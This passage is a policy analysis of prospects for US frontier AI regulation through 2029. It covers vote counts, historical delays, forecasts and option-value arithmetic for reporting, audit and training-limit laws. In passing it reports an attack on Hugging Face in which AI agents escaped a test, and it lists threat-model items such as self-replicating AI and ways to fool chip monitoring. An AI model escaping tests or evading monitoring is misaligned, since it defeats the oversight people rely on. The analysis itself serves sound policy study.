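Companies can also affect results without faking anything. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time (a p-value below 0.10). A joint study with academics on the 2020 election used the usual, stricter limit of 0.05. It estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before a correction for testing many outcomes and 0.076 after it. The researchers therefore reported no significant effect, although the corrected result would have met the limit Meta used in its study of benefits.

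The stricter test was right for the election study, which had many outcomes, so the example shows a problem with the loose standard for benefits more than with that study. But a reader who sees only the headlines would conclude that Facebook helps people and doesn't affect elections.

Many researchers also have financial ties to the companies. Meta's website names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, while a search of one database found only 472 independent academic papers that acknowledge its funding. These figures suggest that some researchers don't disclose the funding, but they can't show how many, because one is a count of people and the other of papers, and some recipients may never have published on the subject.

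Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples rather than a systematic survey, and they don't accuse researchers of misconduct. They also don't estimate how far industry money has shifted the findings, or whether better findings would have led Congress to act sooner.

Lawsuits have produced some of the missing evidence. Instagram's head had publicly promoted a "Take a Break" feature, and an internal document at the states' trial showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request data from the largest platforms, and X was fined partly for failing to provide access.

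### How far the comparison with AI goes

Meta and Google both run social media platforms and build frontier AI. The preemption dispute is also nearly the same for social media and AI, and the two disputes became linked in 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn reportedly negotiated over a package that would limit state AI laws in exchange for KOSA and other bills, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*.

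The history of the KIDS Act is encouraging for people who want a federal floor for AI. The March version would have displaced similar state laws, and a House committee approved it along party lines. The June version leaves stricter state laws in place, and it won more than two-thirds of the votes cast in the House. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) lists other changes that also strengthened the bill, so the change on state laws may not have been decisive.

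The Kids Online Safety Act is a less encouraging precedent for advocates who count on divisions among AI companies. It stalled even though Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it in 2024.

The comparison between social media and AI is weakest on liability law. Section 230, passed in 1996, protects companies from liability for what other people write, but a chatbot generates its own answers. Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 covers those answers, so AI companies can't count on it. They would have to secure their own protection, as OpenAI tried to do in Illinois. If Congress granted it now, it could last for decades, as Section 230 has.

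Free speech is also a smaller obstacle to regulating frontier AI than to regulating social media, because auditing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't restrict what teenagers can read. Companies could still challenge disclosure rules as compelled speech, though courts are more lenient when a rule requires only uncontroversial facts about a product.

Lawsuits are a worse substitute for legislation on frontier AI than for legislation on social media. After press reports in 2021 about Meta's internal research, states investigated the company, sued it in 2023 and settled in 2026. That settlement can still protect children who join Instagram next year. But a court can't do much about a model whose weights are already public, or compensate the victims of a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company that caused it.

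## How long will frontier AI regulation stay politically feasible?

How long regulation stays feasible depends on what the law would do. Congress could probably still pass a useful law on incident reports ten years from now. A limit on training might stop working within a few years of the first truly dangerous model, and Congress is very unlikely to pass one before 2029. The time left to pass a useful law on audits falls somewhere between the two.

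### Three histories, two rates

People who expect a long wait for AI law usually point to tobacco, fossil fuels and social media. Each delay in the table starts in the year shown in the second column.

| | Harm became widely known | First binding federal limit | Act of Congress giving broad control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950 | 1970 (20 years) | 2009 (59 years) |
| Greenhouse gases | 1988 | 2010 (22 years) | None after 38 years |
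| Social media | 2018 | 2025 (7 years) | None after 8 years |

For social media, the starting point is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the binding limit is the law on taking down intimate images. (The TikTok law of 2024 was about who owned one company.)

We can't simply average the delays in the last column, because two of them haven't ended. A better method is to divide the number of laws by all the years of waiting, including the years that have produced nothing so far:

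Broad control: 1 ÷ (59 + 38 + 8) ≈ 1% a year

First binding limit: 3 ÷ (20 + 22 + 7) ≈ 6% a year

The same three histories therefore suggest an average wait of about 100 years or about 16 years, depending on what counts as regulation. The 1% annual rate behind the 100-year figure is very uncertain because it is based on only one law. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 5% a year.

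A bigger problem is that people choose these industries as examples because they are famous for delaying regulation. Congress created a consumer finance regulator two years after the 2008 crisis, and the Department of Homeland Security a year after the September 11 attacks. Someone who looked only at those cases would conclude that Congress acts quickly. To estimate how often industries delay regulation, a researcher would need a list of all the industries whose products turned out to be dangerous, including those that Congress regulated without much of a fight.

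### What is different about AI

AI changes much faster than cigarettes did. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. He also writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Suppose that inspectors can find a cluster of 10,000 chips but not one of 100. The time it takes for the requirement to fall that far is

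log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years at the slowest rate

log 100 ÷ log 60 ≈ 1.1 years at the fastest

Starting from 100,000 chips, it takes 6.3 or 1.7 years to reach the cutoff of 100 chips. So a limit on training could stop controlling access to a given capability about one to six years after a company first reaches it. The cutoff is only an illustration, and better chips would shorten these times. But this period begins only when somebody trains a dangerous model, which may not have happened yet.

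The public also turned against AI early. About half of American men smoked when scientists showed that cigarettes cause cancer, but by Election Day 2026, two-thirds of voters already thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites. In the same poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports. The Republican figure matters more for federal law, which can't pass without Republican votes.

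Divisions among AI companies should help too, though not by much. The 2009 climate bill failed even though utilities were split over it. The split over AI may also narrow. Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who left Leading the Future, has started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

Rivalry with China gives AI companies an argument against regulation that tobacco companies never had. White House aides believe that any slowdown could hurt a narrow American lead, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025). When Trump signed his order against state AI laws, he said, "There's only going to be one winner here" (The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws*). This is a serious objection to a training limit that binds only American companies, but a weak one to incident reports, which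 hardly slow anyone down.

The same rivalry makes it easier to pass laws restricting China's access to AI chips. Lau and colleagues report that the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which supporters want in the annual defense bill, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Nvidia has also said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A government that later wanted to limit AI training would need to know where the chips are, so laws aimed at China could keep such limits feasible for longer.

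### Which losses would be permanent?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. His August 2026 paper examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such a halt. He starts from a plan in which governments ban training above a set amount of computing power and move large clusters into monitored data centers. They would also restrict research that would make the ban easy to evade and let rival countries check their compliance.

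He then lists 15 developments that could make the plan unworkable, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI companies' influence; countries refusing inspections; weak enforcement; ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Difficult | Society's dependence on AI; untracked chips; wider chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failed research restrictions; geopolitical change |
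| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new kinds of AI; development of a dangerous model; release of a dangerous model; release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |

Everything in the last row is technical. If Barnett is right, lobbying and super PACs can't close the window permanently by themselves.

He doesn't explain why he rates company influence as reversible, but the tobacco companies' defeats in the 1990s support him. But the rating doesn't account for how long a reversal takes, which matters if a dangerous model appears in the meantime. Barnett warns that AI companies could also use their own AI systems to sway the public, which tobacco companies couldn't do, and he cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

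Barnett rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse because he expects the economy, the armed forces and daily life to rely on it increasingly. He also argues that dependence and company influence make each other worse. The rating seems right for investors but too pessimistic for users. His plan would let people keep using existing AI systems, so a hospital that relies on one would lose only future improvements. However, the owners of data centers built for ever larger training runs could lose a lot of money.

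In November 2026, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned, and Trump and Vance then pressed the board to take him back. This hints at how politicians might react to such losses, though nobody can show that the share price motivated Trump and Vance. A president would probably hesitate to sign a law that he expected to cause a similar loss. Reporting and audit rules carry much less of this risk because they let AI systems and data centers keep running.

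The case for Barnett's "almost impossible" rating is strongest when a dangerous model's weights are public. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a few chips can run a model that needed tens of thousands for training. Even extreme measures such as shutting down the internet might not stop a model that could spread by itself.

The same rating for a model that a company has developed but not released depends on a very demanding standard, which is proving to a rival country that the developer has deleted every copy of the weights. Training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove that they are all gone. An audit law doesn't need that proof, and the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 without it. Barnett accepts that close monitoring of training matters less to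 governments that are satisfied with liability or reporting rules. His ratings are therefore most useful for judging limits on training, and much less useful for judging the laws that Congress is most likely to pass.

He also finds no clear points of no return. Governments may learn that they have passed one only afterwards.

### A race between two rates

Suppose a law has a yearly rate *a* of passing, and the window has a yearly rate *c* of closing for good. If both rates are constant and independent of each other, the chance that the law comes first is

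a ÷ (a + c)

If the law rate is 10% and the closing rate is 5%, for example, the law is twice as likely as the closure to happen in any short period, so the chance that the law comes first is 10 ÷ 15, or 67%.

Barnett's ratings help determine what to count in each rate. A lobbying campaign that Congress can later overcome temporarily lowers *a*. The release of a dangerous model raises *c*.

| Assumptions | *a* | *c* | Chance the law comes first |
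|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of broad acts in the three histories; slow closing | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Rate of binding limits in the three histories; slow closing | 6% | 5% | 55% |
| Lasting public anger; slow closing | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| Lasting public anger; fast closing | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| Industry blocks most bills; fast closing | 3% | 30% | 9% |

Apart from the two historical rates, these numbers are guesses. None is absurd, yet the answer ranges from 9% to 75%, so the model is useless as a forecast.

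The model is more useful for showing when lobbying does permanent damage. Suppose a law has a 15% yearly rate of passing, and lobbying halves it. If the window for regulation closes at a rate of 5% a year, the chance that the law passes in time drops from 75% to 60%. If the window closes at only 0.5% a year, the chance drops from 97% to 94%, because supporters have plenty of time to try again. Anyone who calls AI money an urgent threat to regulation therefore has to show that something else is closing the window.

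Real rates aren't constant or independent. A disaster could make Congress far more willing to act, but it could also be the event that makes the law too late. The chance of passing a law also depends on who holds office, which is easier to study than the other inputs.

### The votes until January 2029

Democrats will have 56 senators in the Congress that starts in January 2027. They will have at least 259 House members, with three seats undecided on 2 December, according to Skinner (2026) in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*.

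| Goal | Votes required | Republicans required if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Get past a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 31 |

The override figures assume that every member votes. The House range depends on a recount in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes, and two runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December.

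A narrow bill could realistically win four Republican senators. Josh Hawley, for example, has already joined the Democrat Chris Murphy in proposing to make AI developers liable for hacking by their agents. But the bill would need another Republican for each Democrat who votes no, and Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes on AI, according to the National Law Review. Some Democrats want to give AI companies federal charters like those of banks.

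Overriding a veto would be much harder, since around 30 House Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party. In practice, Trump would have to sign a federal law for it to pass before 2029, perhaps as part of a bill that is too important for him to reject.

Trump might not sign an AI bill from a Democratic Congress. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" such a Congress passed, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, though he later talked of working with Democrats on health care. He has also written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI. Yet in May 2026 his administration considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the FDA's reviews, according to National Law Review's *How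 AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The order Trump eventually signed made participation voluntary. He may object less to controlling AI companies than to letting Congress write the rules.

Democrats can do some things without Trump. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points to hearings, subpoenas and Senate votes on nominees. Congress could also use spending bills to fund technical staff who test AI, or to cut off money for lawsuits against state AI laws. Trump would have to sign those bills, but Democrats would have leverage because the government needs funding. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

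The prospects for regulation also depend on who controls the congressional schedule. In 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican committee chair in the House, and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell agreed on a national privacy bill. The night before Rodgers's committee was due to consider it, Speaker Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise held a call with the committee's Republicans, and she had to cancel the meeting. From January, neither Johnson nor Scalise will control the House's agenda. Cantwell, who wants independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, is likely to chair the Senate committee responsible for AI.

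States can pass AI laws without Trump's signature. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and have little reason to help pass a federal ceiling on AI regulation that would stop those states from acting.

Neither party has an obvious advantage in the 2028 Senate elections. Leaving out Florida and Ohio, Republicans will defend 17 seats and Democrats 15, according to 270toWin's *Partisan Composition of 2026 Senate Elections*. Democrats would need a net gain of four seats to reach a majority of 60. The end of Trump's veto in January 2029 is a bigger change, although his successor might be just as opposed to AI regulation.

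The model gives a rough idea of how much a two-year wait could lower the chance that a law passes before the window closes. Suppose a law passes at a rate of 5% a year until January 2029 and 25% a year afterwards. Compared with a 25% rate from the start, the wait lowers the chance from 71% to 62% if the window closes at a rate of 10% a year, and from 45% to 30% if it closes at 30% a year.

### What forecasters expected

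The available forecasts all predate the 2026 elections and the attack on Hugging Face, and most come from small groups of people.

Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) had the most forecasters. In August 2025, 72 people put the chance that the government would get such a veto over frontier AI before 2028 at 10%, or about 4% a year.

Betting markets are less informative than they look. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed a 28% chance. A bill could qualify by, for example, banning the release of certain models or restricting how companies train them. By early June the price had dropped to 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, which republishes market prices. Total trading grew by little more than $1,000 in between, so a few small bets could have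 caused the whole drop.

Some forecasts on play-money sites are even worse. In December 2025, *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 34% chance of binding national safety requirements by 1 January 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a similar event 1%. The play-money site also rated a law before 2029 as more likely than a law before 2030, which is impossible because any law before 2029 is also before 2030.

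Forecasters' ranking of different laws is probably more reliable than their percentages. In October 2025, forecasters on *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave Congress a 29% chance of passing rules based on risk categories by January 2027, compared with 23% for greater liability and 13% for limits on large models. Forecasters didn't think the industry was sure to get its way either. A month later, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38%.

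### A range for each type of law

The ranges below are judgements based on the vote counts and technical estimates above. The second column covers federal statutes enacted before Trump leaves office, and the third assumes nobody has yet released a catastrophically dangerous model.

| Type of law | Chance by January 2029 | How long it could still have effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 25–45% | Ten years or more | Moderate |
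| Outside audits | 10–30% | 5 to 15 years | Low to moderate |
| Limits on training | 1–5% | One to six years after the first dangerous model | Low |

A reporting law has the best prospects because it costs companies little and could fit into a defense bill. Several states already require reports, so Congress has laws it can copy. Jones Walker thinks the security of AI agents may be the easiest AI issue for a divided Congress, and members of both parties have sponsored a bill to set standards for agent security. Reporting rules can keep working as long as identifiable companies build the leading models.

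Audit requirements are harder to pass, mainly because the parties disagree about whether federal rules should displace state ones. The FRONTIER Act's two sponsors no longer agree on this either. But the companies that signed the White House accord have already accepted the idea of outside auditors, and if Congress doesn't act, other states could copy Illinois's audit law.

Limits on training have enthusiastic supporters but nowhere near enough votes to pass. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public from AI's risks. Trump would almost certainly veto it. A power to suspend a single dangerous model, as in the FRONTIER Act, is more likely to become law, probably about as likely as audits. A friendlier president in 2029 could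 make broader limits several times more likely, but by then they might be much harder to enforce.

A deadly accident that people clearly blamed on AI would raise all three chances, as would an indication from Trump that he was willing to sign a bill. If voters lost interest in AI before Congress voted, the odds for audits would probably fall furthest, because audits depend on details that companies can quietly weaken. The third column depends more on engineering. Reliable tracking of AI chips could make a training limit last years longer, but the public release of a dangerous model could end it within days.

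## Should lawmakers act now or wait for more evidence?

Lawmakers should probably pass light reporting and audit rules now, along with more burdensome limits that take effect only if AI systems prove dangerous. Waiting makes sense when better evidence is coming and a good law will still be possible once it arrives. More evidence about frontier AI is coming, but lawmakers may no longer be able to pass a good law by then.

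### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government is deciding whether to clear a forest for farmland. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not how valuable the forest will turn out to be. It can't undo the clearing, but if it waits, it can still clear the forest later, when it will know more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while learning more "quasi-option value."

Arrow and Fisher worked out this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Henry in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

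Fisher (1997) restates the two conditions in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something from it, and the information has value only if they can still choose.

### A law that costs 10 and may prevent a loss of 100

Suppose a law on frontier AI costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, in billions of dollars or any other unit. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real. If it isn't, the law achieves nothing. Passing the law now is worth

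0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20

If lawmakers wait until they know for certain, they will pay for the law only if they need it:

0.3 × (100 − 10) = 27

The quasi-option value is the difference, 7. It comes from the 70% chance of saving the law's cost of 10.

But waiting is worth 27 only if lawmakers can still pass the law. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth 27*q*, and it beats acting now only if

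*q* > 20 ÷ 27 ≈ 74%

At the 5% yearly closing rate considered earlier, the window would have roughly a 90% chance of still being open after two years, compared with roughly half at the 30% rate. The two rates therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether lawmakers should wait.

Strictly, *q* is the chance of passing an effective law once everyone knows the danger is real. Proof of danger would win votes for such a law, so *q* may be higher than today's politics suggest. But if the proof is a disaster involving a model that anyone can download, passing a law may no longer help.

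The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how likely a later law must be for waiting to be the better choice.

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if a later law is certain | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 27 | 74% |
| The law costs 1 | 29 | 29.7 | 98% |
| The law costs 20 | 10 | 24 | 42% |
| 20 of the 100 is lost during the wait | 20 | 21 | 95% |
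| The new evidence is right only 80% of the time | 20 | 20.2 | 99% |
| The danger is only 5% likely | −5 | 4.5 | Any |
| The early law prevents only 60 of the 100 | 8 | 27 | 30% |
| An unneeded law costs 30 | 6 | 27 | 22% |

Laws are most urgent when they cost little relative to the loss they prevent, because waiting then saves little. A reporting law that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5 has the same 42% threshold as a law that costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100.

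Harm during the wait quickly removes the advantage of waiting. If more than about 23 of the 100 is lost in that time, acting now is better even if Congress is certain to be able to act later. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes a similar point about climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming.

The row on imperfect evidence is more surprising, because waiting adds only 0.2 if the evidence is wrong one time in five, both when the danger is real and when it isn't. Evidence about AI is likely to be at least this ambiguous. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could escape a test, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

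The probability of the danger matters more than any of this. If it is below 10%, this law isn't worth passing yet. The OECD describes a similar result from a study of Costa Rican forests, where quasi-option value mattered much less than the value the researchers placed on the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Many people who disagree about whether to wait to regulate AI probably disagree mainly about how dangerous it is.

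### When not acting is irreversible

In the forest example, the irreversible choice is to act, but for AI it may be to wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) studied this problem in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, using the example of polluted lakes. Pollution can let other species replace trout, which may not return even after the water is clean.

Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if a government that does not act during it expects that acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. Information that arrives after a critical period can help only a government that has already acted, so the prospect of learning more becomes a reason to act.

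But this result holds only if the deadline is now. If the damage becomes irreversible later, the government can still learn and act before then, so the prospect of learning may favour either acting now or waiting.

Nobody knows whether frontier AI is in a critical period. Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may not see the deadline coming. This is a good argument for precautions with few drawbacks, but a weaker one for measures with serious drawbacks, because an unseen deadline lowers *q* by an unknown amount.

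Fisher and Hanemann also assume that a government can stop controlling pollution if it learns the controls are unnecessary. A federal AI law would be much harder to undo, which is one of the better reasons to wait.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson sees AI as the latest in a long line of technologies, including the printing press, comic books and video games, that people admired, then feared and then regulated. He argues that lawmakers can't gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write detailed rules, and that early rules may lock in early designs. Comic books are a reassuring precedent because they turned out to be mostly harmless, but other regulated products, such as cigarettes, did not.

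Early AI rules have already had trouble identifying the models they were meant to cover. After governments set the first computing thresholds, developers found that they could make models much more capable by training them further to reason through problems. Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many thresholds would have missed these reasoning models, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

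This is Collingridge's dilemma, and it can change the answer in the worked example. If the early law prevents only 60 of the 100 because it has the wrong target, waiting is better as long as the chance of a later law, *q*, is above 30%. If lawmakers also have the same chance *q* of correcting the early law later, at no extra cost, the early law is worth 8 + 12*q*, and waiting is better only if *q* is above 53%. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether Congress would return to the subject after passing a first law.

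If an unneeded law stays in force so long that its cost rises from 10 to 30, acting now is worth only 6.

Early rules can also protect the largest companies. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller companies that may struggle to comply. But waiting doesn't stop large companies from shaping the rules, and they could shape a later law even more if their political power keeps growing.

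Dickinson would rely mostly on courts applying general law. Ball is also sceptical of regulators, but he thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern frontier AI development. Judges and juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. Victims would have a reason to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in such lawsuits goes to victims.

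### Ball's private regulators

Ball thinks frontier AI needs some form of oversight but opposes a central government regulator, partly because regulators often defer to companies that know more than they do. He worries at least as much about the other groups that would lobby the agency. AI threatens the business of doctors, lawyers, schools and media companies, and a central regulator would give them one place to ask for protection. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review an AI system's work.

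He also doubts that Congress would fund the regulator properly. The government bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties, but Ball reports that it is short of money and uses outdated computer systems.

His alternative works like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers.
2. A developer can choose one of these bodies and accept yearly audits.
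3. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer for damages, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. If a private body neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses the protection.

The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. A careful company would have a reason to avoid a body that also certified careless ones. The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still face lawsuits over an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

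Competition between private bodies might produce better safety tests than a slow agency would. But developers would choose their own regulators and might well pay them. Banks had a similar arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits.

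The liability protection is the riskiest part of Ball's plan because Congress would find it hard to repeal, as the history of Section 230 suggests. Like Ball's plan, the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private assessors, but it would require the largest developers to undergo their assessments.

### Laws that keep options open

Reporting and audit duties are a sensible first step because they produce the evidence that lawmakers would otherwise wait for. Fisher and Hanemann note that the case for acting is stronger when acting produces useful information. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could also station inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as they do at nuclear plants.

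Companies can weaken a reporting law by narrowing the definition of an incident, as California's treatment of stolen model weights shows. They can also lobby against funding for the office that reads the reports. The greatest danger is that they will accept weak reporting duties in exchange for a ban on stronger state laws, much as cigarette companies accepted warning labels in 1965.

Congress could also pass stricter duties now that start only when a model shows a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Suppose the tests cost 1, and the law costs another 10 only if they detect a real danger. With perfect tests, this version is worth

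0.3 × 90 − 1 = 26

That beats the ordinary law, which is worth 20. It also beats waiting, unless a later law is more than 96% likely. But if the tests miss a real danger more than about 22% of the time, the ordinary law is better.

Current tests may not be good enough. Barnett writes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that researchers struggle to translate scores into levels of risk. Testing a model just before release may also be too late, because the developer may already be using it to build a more dangerous one.

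Companies could support a capability trigger in public while lobbying for a threshold so high that no model would reach it. They could also ask to run the tests themselves. Congress could reduce both risks by letting independent experts choose the tests and applying the stricter duties whenever a developer can't show that its model falls below the threshold.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, limits the damage from a bad early law. But it also lets opponents end a good law by blocking its renewal, without having to win a repeal. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. For AI safety duties, regular reviews without automatic expiry would be a safer choice.

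Sunset clauses are more useful for preemption. After the four-year preemption clause in the 1965 cigarette law expired, Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, but the same act gave the companies a new preemption clause with no expiry date. In an AI law, Congress could make the safety duties permanent and let any limit on state laws expire after a few years, so that companies would have to negotiate again. AI companies will probably ask for temporary duties and permanent limits on state laws.

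Congress could also let an agency update the thresholds that determine which models a law covers. Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a fixed computing threshold could soon exclude dangerous models. The agency would need the power to lower the threshold as well as raise it, but the FRONTIER Act would only let the Commerce Department raise it.

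Companies could lobby the agency directly or sue over each change. They might not need to, since agencies are often reluctant to reopen their own rules. A fixed schedule for reviewing the thresholds would help, as would clear statutory authority, which the EPA lacked when it regulated greenhouse gases.

Ball would rather regulate companies than models, because a company changes less quickly than its products. The revenue thresholds in state laws partly do this. They go out of date more slowly than computing thresholds, but they can exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model.
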